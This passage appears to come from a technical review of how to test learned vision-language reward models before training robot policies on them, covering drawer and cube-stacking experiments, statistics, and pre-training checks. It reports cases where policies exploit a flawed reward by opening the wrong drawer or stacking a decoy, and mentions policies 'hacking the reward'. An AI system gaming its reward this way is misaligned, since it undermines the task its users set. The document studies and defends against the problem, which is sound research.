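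Training on Robometer's reward raised the success rate by making the robot better at opening drawers, but the robot got no better at choosing the right one. Among attempts that ended in either a success or a wrong-object failure, 55% were successes before training and 52% after training on Robometer. Training on the completion signal raised this share to 66%.

A second starting policy, on a different drawer layout, shows the same pattern in individual attempts. Luo and colleagues ran the policy from the same 512 starting conditions before and after each of five Robometer training runs, for a total of 2,560 before-and-after pairs. Among attempts that first failed in some way other than a wrong-object failure, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Changes between the right and wrong drawer nearly cancelled out, with 45 successes becoming wrong-object failures and 50 doing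 the reverse.

### Tests on a real robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm without further training. The drawer cabinet and cameras matched the simulated scene. They tested the starting policy 120 times and the policies trained with each reward 120 times, with 40 trials for each of three training runs.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
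| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Wrong-object failures were 14.2 points more common with Robometer than with the completion signal (95% interval about 4 to 25 points). The evidence that success also rose on the real robot is weaker, because the 6.7-point gain with Robometer has an interval of −2.5 to 16. In an earlier test with 40 trials per policy, wrong-object failures were also more common after Robometer training, but success fell slightly, and neither change was statistically clear.

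No policy learned on the real robot, so these trials show only that the behaviour learned in simulation carries over to hardware.

### Why the overall AUROC looked good

On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer had a high AUROC of 0.850 for separating successes from all failures. When the only failures included were those involving the wrong drawer, its AUROC was 0.539 (95% interval about 0.45 to 0.63), close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

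Each kind of failure counts towards the overall AUROC in proportion to how common it is. The 512 attempts consisted of 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Wrong-object failures therefore made up

λ = 72 / (72 + 352) = 0.17

of all failures. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, because in most of those the robot made little progress and got a low score. Combining the two gives

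0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

With these proportions, the overall AUROC depends little on whether the model distinguishes the right drawer from the wrong one. It would be 0.929 for a model that always scored the right drawer higher, 0.844 for one that ranked the two drawers at random, and 0.759 for one that always scored the wrong drawer higher.

The masking was worse on the second drawer layout. Across 20,992 attempts by the starting policy and the policies trained from it, the overall AUROC was 0.813. But the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.372, so Robometer usually scored attempts on the wrong drawer higher than successes. Of the 16 attempts it scored highest, 13 were wrong-object failures.

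In the earlier example, where a tiny average error ruins a policy, the harmful behaviour made up only 1% of the data. Here it made up 14% of the starting policy's attempts, so more recordings from the same policy wouldn't have fixed the problem, since the overall score would still have mixed the two kinds of failure.

Luo and colleagues also rescored 3,584 attempts after changing only the instruction. The table shows Robometer's average predicted probability of success.

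| Instruction given to Robometer | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but it ignored which drawer the instruction named. When the instruction named the top drawer, Robometer scored the middle drawer even higher than before. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake. This may explain why Robometer did so well in Liang and colleagues' test with videos of different tasks. If most of those tasks differed in the action as well as the object, a model could pass without connecting the object's name to the right object.

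### Why successes and wrong-object failures grow together

A reward model can score successes higher than wrong-object failures and still make both more common. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that keeps the new policy close to the old one. Such training maximizes

J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r] is the average reward under the new policy π, and π₀ is the starting policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over attempts τ by the new policy. It is zero if the two policies behave identically and grows as they move apart. A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one, and a small β lets the reward change it more.

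To find the best policy, define a candidate that reweights the starting policy's attempts:

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the starting policy, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting it into J gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Training makes each attempt more or less likely according to the exponential of its reward.

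To get the share of an outcome c, such as a wrong-object failure, add up the new probabilities of all the attempts with that outcome:

p(c) = p₀(c) · E₀[exp(r/β) | c] / E₀[exp(r/β)]

where p₀(c) is the outcome's share before training and E₀ is an average over the starting policy's attempts. If β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (average reward for c − average reward overall) / β]

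An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. It doesn't need to have the highest reward.

Robometer's scores for the starting policy's drawer attempts averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. Both kinds of drawer opening score far above the overall average, so both should become more common and the other failures less common. Under the approximation with β = 1, success rises from 17.2% to 22.7% and wrong-object failures from 14.1% to 18.2%.

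Luo and colleagues also used the full formula, with β chosen to match the increase in Robometer's score during training. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The actual increases, averaged over all eight training runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula gets both directions right but underestimates the growth in wrong-object failures. It only reweights what the starting policy already did, so it can't account for new behaviour the policy learns. The drawer training also limited the size of each PPO update, which is similar but not identical to the KL penalty.

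A policy that fully maximized its expected reward would choose success, because it has the higher average score. But training usually stops long before that point, and until then the 0.03 gap between the averages for success and wrong-object failure has little effect. If every attempt received exactly the average score for its outcome, reducing β to 0.1 would produce success in 61% of attempts, wrong-object failures in 37%, and almost no other failures.

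### When stronger training makes success fall

Scores vary among episodes with the same outcome. If most of the very highest scores go to wrong-object failures, strong training will eventually replace successes with those failures, which is another case of overoptimization.

Luo and colleagues saw this in a more restricted experiment. They froze the diffusion policy and trained only a small selector, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares attempts within small groups. The selector chose one of 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy to turn into actions. In one run, training on Robometer cut successes from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. With the simulator's completion signal as the reward, the selector reached 54 successes and one wrong-object failure. Tracking the true success rate would have revealed this problem, unlike the one in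 the main drawer experiment.

The restricted experiments covered Robometer and LIV, an older model that scores how well an image matches the instruction. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings. The reweighting formula predicted the changes well in the 26 settings where Luo and colleagues could apply it, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. But these predictions used the reward gain measured after training, so a team couldn't have made them before training.

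Across the drawer runs with Robometer, the growth rule's predictions, which used only average scores from before training, had a correlation of 0.80 with the change in wrong-object failures. The starting policy's AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.10 with the same change. This comparison favours the growth rule, but it covers only five training runs.

### Three arrangements of two cubes

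The growth rule depends on which attempts an outcome competes with. On the drawer task, Luo and colleagues assume that a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt. Outcomes compete differently in their second task, where the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The decoy is either blue or a slightly different red.

The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. When the researchers swapped the cubes, it usually kept picking from the same place. Stacking the decoy on the block is therefore an alternative to stacking the target, so the average score for stacking the decoy should be compared with the average for stacking the target, not with the overall average.

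With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores for stacking the cube from the second position, whichever cube was there. Before training, Luo and colleagues used this pattern to predict the results for three arrangements. The decoy's average score in the last row combines their separate figures for the two colours.

| Arrangement | Average score, decoy stacked | Average score, target stacked | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks, before → after |
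|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on true success removed wrong-object stacks, so the reward again explains why they increased. In the other two, training on Robometer raised task success to 88% and 84%, so swapping two cubes was enough to make a harmful reward useful.

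The last arrangement is a stricter test of the explanation. The policy makes the same choice of position for both decoy colours, and Robometer scores stacking the blue decoy so low that, averaged over both colours, the target's position is the better choice. If the policy could treat each colour separately, the formula predicts that the near-red decoy would replace the target more often. Instead, after training, the target's share of all stacks rose by 52 points with the near-red decoy and 47 points with the blue one, which supports the explanation based on position.

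These results also show how the rule can go wrong. The overall average score was 0.34 in the second arrangement and 0.30 in the last, both below the decoy's average. Comparing the decoy with all attempts, as on the drawer task, would therefore have wrongly predicted an increase in both. Anyone using the rule first has to work out which behaviours the policy will do more of at the expense of others.

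### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the growth rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject or repair the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with.

The check took 120 to 512 attempts in their experiments, few enough for a person to label by hand if there is no simulator. A single training run took 5,040 practice attempts.

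The table shows its results in all nine studies, each combining one starting policy, one task setup and one reward. "Comparison" is the average score of all attempts for the drawer task and the average score of correct stacks for the stacking task. The last column shows the increase in wrong-object failures minus the increase when training on the true reward, in percentage points.

| Study | Wrong-object score | Comparison | Predicted increase? | Difference from true reward |
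|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes (after training) | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | +9.2 |
| Second drawer layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes (after training) | +5.3 |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | +68.8 |
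| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, either decoy | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 0.0 |
| Stacking, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 0.0 |

The check was right in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. This is a good record, but the studies are closely related. After the first drawer result, one could reasonably expect the same from another reward on the same drawer. Someone who guessed that every unrepaired reward would increase wrong-object failures, and that the repair would always work, would have been right in seven of the nine studies. The check did better only on the two stacking arrangements where Robometer caused no harm.

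The check also predicts the direction of the change but not its size. With Robometer, the gap between the wrong-object score and the overall average was 0.29 on the first drawer layout and 0.36 on the second, but wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points on the first and only 3.8 on the second. The size of the increase depends on how strongly training raises the reward, which the starting policy's attempts don't show.

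On the 120 real-robot videos of the starting policy, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall. The check therefore predicts that training on the real robot would also increase these failures, but this is still untested.

The check also works only if someone names the failure in advance. Luo and colleagues knew to look for the upper drawer and the decoy cube. If they had put every failure into one category, its average score would have been below the overall average, and the check would not have flagged a problem. The check also requires examples of the failure from the starting policy, so it can't flag behaviour that first appears during training.

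The evidence is one October 2026 preprint covering two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward. No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared yet. The partly open upper drawer may also have made wrong-object failures more common. But the result doesn't depend on the 20 mm cut-off. With cut-offs from 5 to 50 mm, training on Robometer led to about 8 to 11 points more wrong-object failures than training on the completion signal.

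### Hiding the wrong object's movement

If the check finds a problem, stopping training sooner doesn't solve it. On the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points and success by 1.1 points a quarter of the way through training. By the end, failures of this kind had risen by 3.8 points and success by 8.4. Stopping early would have meant fewer wrong-object failures, but it would also have lost most of the gain in success.

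Comparing scores for two instructions doesn't help either. Luo and colleagues subtracted Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for "open the middle drawer". If Robometer distinguished the two drawers correctly, successes would get higher results than wrong-object failures. Instead, the subtraction made the ranking much worse, lowering the AUROC for successes against those failures to 0.19.

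The paper's solution is to change the images given to the reward model. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, but leaves the robot and the named objects as they were. It then renders the eight frames again and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position, so the robot gets little credit for moving it.

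On the drawer task, this lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19 but barely changed the average for successes, which went from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the completion signal. On the real robot, 10.8% of these policies' attempts were wrong-object failures, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on the original reward. Success rates were about the same, at 18.3% and 17.5% respectively.

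The repair helped even more in the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused harm. Success rose from 19% to 82%, and wrong-object stacks disappeared in all three training runs.

Luo and colleagues tested whether rendering the images a second time could explain the improvement by repeating the process without moving any objects back. Wrong-object failures increased on both tasks. In two of the three stacking runs with this control, success fell from 24 to 1 out of 128. That drop would have exposed the problem, so the stacking task shows the same flaw in the reward, but the success rate doesn't hide it.

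A simpler rule, which gives no reward if any unnamed object moves more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 also nudged another drawer more than 1 mm, so they would have received no reward. Training on this rule cut successes to 25 out of 512.

The repair needs no success labels, but it needs a simulator and a list of the objects the instruction names. A real robot can't replay an attempt with one drawer put back, so the method works only for policies trained in simulation. It also targets only the credit a policy gets for moving other objects. If the robot pulls beside the handle of the correct drawer and nothing else moves, the new images will be the same as the old ones.

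Luo and colleagues also tried a small classifier trained on 384 drawer attempts, with success labels from the simulator. On the second drawer layout, using the classifier alone as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score raised success by 15.5 points, and Robometer alone raised it by 8.4. On this task, a classifier trained on a few hundred labels that distinguished success from opening the wrong drawer raised success more than a general reward model trained on over a million recordings.

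## What does it cost to test a reward by training a policy, and what can be tried first?

Training one policy on a candidate reward can take from about 90 attempts on a real robot to more than 5,000 in simulation, and a reliable comparison needs several runs for each reward. Quicker tests can find many of the reward's faults before training. The best-supported test is to use the reward to score a few hundred attempts by the starting policy. This predicts which failures will become more common during training, but not how well the trained policy will perform.

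### Attempts, resets and calls to the reward model

The table gives the cost of one training run in three published experiments.

| Experiment | Training | Calls to the reward model | Test of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, real arm | 6,000 steps (at least 86 attempts) | One per attempt | 20 attempts |
| *Large Reward Models*, ManiSkill3 | About 768,000 steps | About 77,000 | Five evaluation seeds |
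| Luo and colleagues, simulated drawer | 5,040 attempts (1.5 million steps) | 5,040 | 512 attempts |

Training on a real robot takes few attempts here, but someone usually has to put the objects back after each one. Lee and colleagues trained policies on two tasks with three sources of reward, which took at least 516 attempts if they ran each combination once. Testing the six trained policies and the starting policy took another 160. If the arm takes five steps per second and each reset takes half a minute, the training and testing would take about eight hours. With five training runs per combination, they would take about 40 hours. A person also had to label every attempt in the two runs with human rewards, at least 172 in total.

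Simulators reset themselves and can label attempts automatically, so researchers can run far more training in simulation. The same number of attempts would be impractical on most real robots, where 5,040 attempts at a minute and a half each would take 126 hours.

The number of calls to the reward model depends on how often it gives a score. Schroeder and colleagues designed SOLE-R1 to score every step, or only some steps and fill in the rewards between them by linear interpolation. On their real robot, it scored 20 frames per attempt. At that rate, 5,040 attempts would need about 100,000 calls, which would take 14 hours at half a second per call. Scoring each attempt only once would reduce the total to 42 minutes.

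Zhang and colleagues suggest using a small, fast model for frequent updates and calling a large one only at important or uncertain moments. This would save time, but the small model would give most of the rewards, so it would need its own accuracy test.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose two rewards produce policies with true success rates of p₁ and p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs about

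n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. For success rates of 50% and 60%, this gives about 385. The table uses a slightly more exact version of the formula.

| True success rates | Trials needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 80% | 39 |
| 50% and 90% | 20 |

Lee and colleagues ran 20 trials per policy on their robot, which is likely to reveal only a gap at least as wide as the one in the last row.

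Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials per reward on their real arm. In the main comparison they alternated between policies so that any gradual change in the robot or the scene would affect them all. Policies trained on Robometer had a success rate 2.5 percentage points lower than policies trained on the simulator's completion signal, with a 95% interval from 13.3 points lower to 7.5 points higher. The trials were enough to show the large difference in wrong-object failures, but not which reward led to more successes.

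Their simulated comparison of the same two rewards used ten training runs, totaling 50,400 practice attempts. The success rate of Robometer's policies was 3.7 percentage points lower, with an interval from 7.6 points lower to no difference.

The sample-size formula covers only the noise in testing finished policies. Training the same policy again on the same reward can also give a different result. If a team trains m policies on a reward and tests each one n times, the variance of the average success rate is

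σ²/m + p(1 − p)/(mn)

where σ is the spread in true success rates between training runs. Testing each policy more often shrinks only the second term.

Policies trained on the same reward can differ a little or a lot from one training run to the next. On Luo and colleagues' second drawer layout, the five policies trained on Robometer succeeded between 150 and 172 times out of 512, a spread that chance in testing could easily produce. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three policies to open a drawer, using CLIP's similarity score as the reward. Success averaged 33% with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what one policy that always succeeded and two that never did would give. Testing those three policies hundreds more times would reveal little about how a fourth would perform.

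The number of training runs also limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. A permutation test shuffles the reward labels among the runs and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. With m runs for each of two rewards, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

2 / C(2m, m)

where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m runs out of 2m. This is 0.10 for three runs per reward, 0.029 for four and 0.008 for five. So three runs per reward, a common choice, can never reach 5% significance on this test, even if every run with one reward beats every run with the other. Luo and colleagues' result for wrong-object failures, with five runs per reward, has a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible.

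### A good policy doesn't prove that the reward is accurate

Even when policy success is measured precisely, it depends on the whole training setup, including exploration and resets, as well as the reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that a better policy doesn't by itself show that the reward tracks progress faithfully. The starting policy and the algorithm also affect the result. In *RynnValue*, for example, Robometer's rewards helped far more offline than online.

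*VLM-AR3L* contains a case where policy success would rank the rewards wrongly. On a Minecraft cow-milking task, the agent trained on the learned reward succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 38% for an agent trained on a detailed ground-truth reward. The learned reward can't, by definition, be more accurate than the ground truth, but it may have been easier to learn from. The figures are also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues describe them as averages over three training runs with five test episodes each, and 15 yes-or-no results can't average exactly 95%. The score must include something more.

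Control runs help separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the rest of the setup. Training with the true reward shows whether the policy can learn the task at all. Comparison with a constant-reward run shows how much of the policy's performance comes from the learned reward. Each control takes as much compute as a run with the reward being tested.

### When a reward model is too slow to test

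The computation needed for a full test affects which offline scores researchers report. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) introduces LAGO, a system that plans a robot's actions from a written instruction. At each decision, its planner scores 3,000 candidate action sequences in ten rounds of 300, sampling each later round around the best 30 from the round before.

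The researchers wanted to compare LAGO with vision-language rewards in the same kind of planner. They could do this with LIV, which took 3.7 milliseconds per image after fine-tuning, whereas Robo-Dopamine took 451 milliseconds. If each model scored only the last image of each sequence, one image at a time, a single decision would take 11 seconds with LIV and nearly 23 minutes with Robo-Dopamine.

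Barbeau and colleagues therefore left Robo-Dopamine out of the planning test and compared its value-order correlation (VOC) with LAGO's. On the instruction "lock the window", VOC was 0.97 for LAGO and 0.69 for Robo-Dopamine, and LAGO also had a higher average VOC across all goals in that environment. They conclude that LAGO gives the better reward signal.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. LAGO had learned from successful demonstrations in the same environment, with each image labelled by how far through the recording it came, and VOC tests almost exactly what those labels taught. Robo-Dopamine had no such training. A planner also has to reject thousands of bad action sequences, and VOC on successful recordings doesn't test whether it can.

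Robo-Dopamine was fast enough for a better offline test. At 451 milliseconds per image, it could score 1,000 images from failed and successful attempts in under eight minutes. The study's planning results could also have helped to check VOC. Fine-tuning LIV raised its planning success from 9% to 53% in one environment and from 12.5% to 49% in another. But the VOC comparison covers only LAGO and Robo-Dopamine, so it doesn't show whether VOC would have predicted LIV's gains.

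### A hundred image pairs per task

Like RL-VLM-F, *VLM-AR3L* learns its rewards from a vision-language model's choices between pairs of images. Two small networks supply the rewards during training, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the vision-language model at every step, but the quality of the rewards still depends on that model.

Chen and colleagues compared models for this purpose by their accuracy on 100 image pairs for each of ten tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best average, about 82%, and ranked first on six tasks. Phi-3.5-Vision was much less accurate on average but better at judging cow-milking and sheep-shearing, scoring 90% on each, compared with Gemini's 78% and 80%.

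This test needs only 1,000 comparisons per model, and it clearly identifies models that do little better than guessing. But an accuracy of 80% on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the test can't reliably separate models with similar scores.

CLIP's accuracy on image pairs also poorly predicted how well its reward would train a policy. On straightening a rope and on robot soccer, CLIP picked the right image 54% and 56% of the time, close to guessing, but policies trained on its reward reached 100% success. On shearing a sheep, its accuracy was 64%, but success was only 40%. Across the ten tasks, the correlation between accuracy and success was about 0.23.

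Two things weaken this comparison. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the same reward quality can lead to very different success rates. Chen and colleagues also tested the best checkpoint from each run, which credits a policy that succeeded at one point in training and then got worse. Still, a team that required 60% accuracy would have rejected CLIP on both of those tasks.

### Four tests between a benchmark and a full run

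The next table compares four tests that use the policy a team actually plans to train.

| Test | Cost in practice | What it can miss | Evidence that it forecasts training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the starting policy's attempts | 120 to 512 labelled attempts | Behaviour that first appears during training | Nine closely related studies |
| Check the highest-scored attempts | A few dozen labels on the same recordings | Rewards too flat to guide learning | Indirect |
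| Short runs in simulation | 1,260 attempts for a quarter of a drawer run | Faults that grow slowly | No direct study found |
| Track true success during training | Dozens to hundreds of labels per checkpoint | Failures that the labels don't separate | Detects faults only once training has begun |

### Scoring the starting policy's attempts

Luo and colleagues' check compares the average reward for a named failure with the average for the attempts it competes with. It requires 2% to 10% as many practice attempts as one training run. The labeling is also manageable. If a person needs 30 seconds per video, labeling 120 attempts takes an hour and labeling 512 takes a little over four.

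The number of attempts limits which failures the check can find. If a failure makes up a share f of the starting policy's behaviour, the chance of seeing no example in n attempts is

(1 − f)ⁿ

A test of 120 attempts has about a 5% chance of missing a failure that occurs 2.5% of the time. A test of 512 attempts has about the same chance of missing one that occurs 0.6% of the time. Training can make failures this rare much more common if the reward gives them high scores.

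Averages for uncommon failures also come from very few recordings. On the real robot, only 10 of the starting policy's 120 attempts were wrong-object failures. Their average reward was so far above the overall average that ten recordings were probably enough, but a smaller gap would require more.

### Checking the highest-scored attempts

A team can use the same recordings to see what happens when the reward has more influence. It picks the attempt with the highest predicted reward out of several and checks whether that attempt really succeeded. This doesn't need new attempts for every pick. Sort N stored attempts from the lowest predicted reward to the highest. If n of them are drawn at random, the attempt in place i has the highest reward in the draw with probability

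C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Adding up these probabilities for the attempts that succeeded gives the expected success rate of the picks. With 512 attempts and draws of 64, the pick is one of the 16 highest-scored attempts in almost nine in ten draws, so a person could label those 16 first.

It is important to record the types of failure as well as the number. In Luo and colleagues' recordings from the second drawer layout, 30% of all attempts succeeded and 17% were wrong-object failures. Among the 256 attempts that Robometer scored highest, the success rate was higher, at 39%, but 61% were wrong-object failures. Ten videos chosen at random from those 256 would almost certainly have included at least one such failure.

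Picking the best attempt is a milder test than reinforcement learning. The KL divergence between the picks and the starting policy's behaviour is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the highest-reward attempt out of 16 gives a KL divergence from the starting policy of at most about 1.8 nats, and picking from 256 raises that limit only to about 4.5, so a much larger n adds fairly little. Reinforcement learning can move further from the starting policy and find behaviour that none of the recorded attempts contain. If attempts begin from different positions, picking the highest reward may also favour easy starts over good actions.

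A reward model can be good at picking out successful attempts and still be hard to train on. Zhang and colleagues note that tests of this kind mainly measure how well a model compares attempts. If a model scores every success 0.4 and every failure 0.3, the highest-scored attempt will be a success whenever there is one, but a training recipe that ends an attempt only when the score exceeds 0.6 would never detect a success.

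In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), a policy proposes several action sequences, a video model predicts how each would end, and a vision-language model selects one for the robot to carry out. A gripper 1 mm out of place can make the attempt fail, so the paper stresses training the vision-language model on the policy's own failures. Precision also matters when checking the model's selections, because a blurred prediction could hide an error that small.

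No published study seems to have tested whether best-of-n results predict reinforcement learning results across many vision-language rewards. *RynnValue* comes closest. Its two reward models ranked in the same order whether they were used to choose among four action sequences or to train policies. With language models, Kim and colleagues found a strong link between best-of-n and PPO results, but their test took far more computing than most teams could devote to each candidate.

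### Short runs in simulation

Unlike an evaluation on recordings, a short training run tests how the reward and the algorithm work together. It can quickly show that a reward gives the policy nothing to learn from, or that the policy has found an easy way to raise the predicted reward.

*VLM-AR3L* includes a small environment, RingWorld, that reveals a fault in reward design. The agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. An agent trained on a reward that gives each position a fixed score failed, while one trained on a reward that compares its current and earlier positions succeeded. No fixed scores can work here, because each position would have to score higher than the one before it, and after a full circle the starting point would have to score higher than itself. This problem would remain even if a model judged every short move correctly.

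Faults that grow slowly are harder to catch. On Luo and colleagues' second drawer layout, wrong-object failures had barely increased a quarter of the way through training. A team that stopped then would probably have dismissed the change as noise, since even the final increase had an interval of ±3 points.

The reward itself may also change after a short run ends. In *VLM-AR3L*, the reward networks continue to be trained as the agent reaches new situations. Chen and colleagues scored the same expert demonstration at 512,000 and 942,000 training steps. The scores for individual images changed substantially, but the comparisons between images were more consistent. A check before or early in training covers only the reward as it is at that point.

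Results in a simulator may not carry over to a robot either. The wrong-object failures that Luo and colleagues saw in simulation also occurred on a robot, but RoboReward 8B trained good policies on a real arm and gave no gain in the ManiSkill3 simulator. A team could have rejected a useful reward after a short simulated run.

### Tracking true success during training

Once training starts, the safest check is to compare predicted reward with a measure of success that doesn't depend on the reward model. Schroeder and colleagues' plots of perceived and true success show that both are needed, because low true success alone could mean either that the policy is hacking the reward or that the reward is too weak to learn from.

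In simulation, testing a reward by training a policy mainly requires extra attempts. Luo and colleagues tested each policy on the second drawer layout 512 times at each of four stages of training. This added 2,048 attempts to the 5,040 used for practice, an increase of about 41%. They recommend such independent measurements. The labels also have to separate wrong-object failures from other failures, or a rising success rate can hide them.

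On a real robot, a person could label a random sample of the practice attempts. In a run of 5,040 attempts, labelling one in ten gives about 126 labels for each quarter of training, enough to measure the success rate to within about 9 percentage points. This would hardly work for Lee and colleagues' runs because they were so short. Labelling one in five attempts would give only about 17 labels in the whole run, with a margin of error of up to 24 points, while labelling every attempt would require the work that the reward model was meant to replace.
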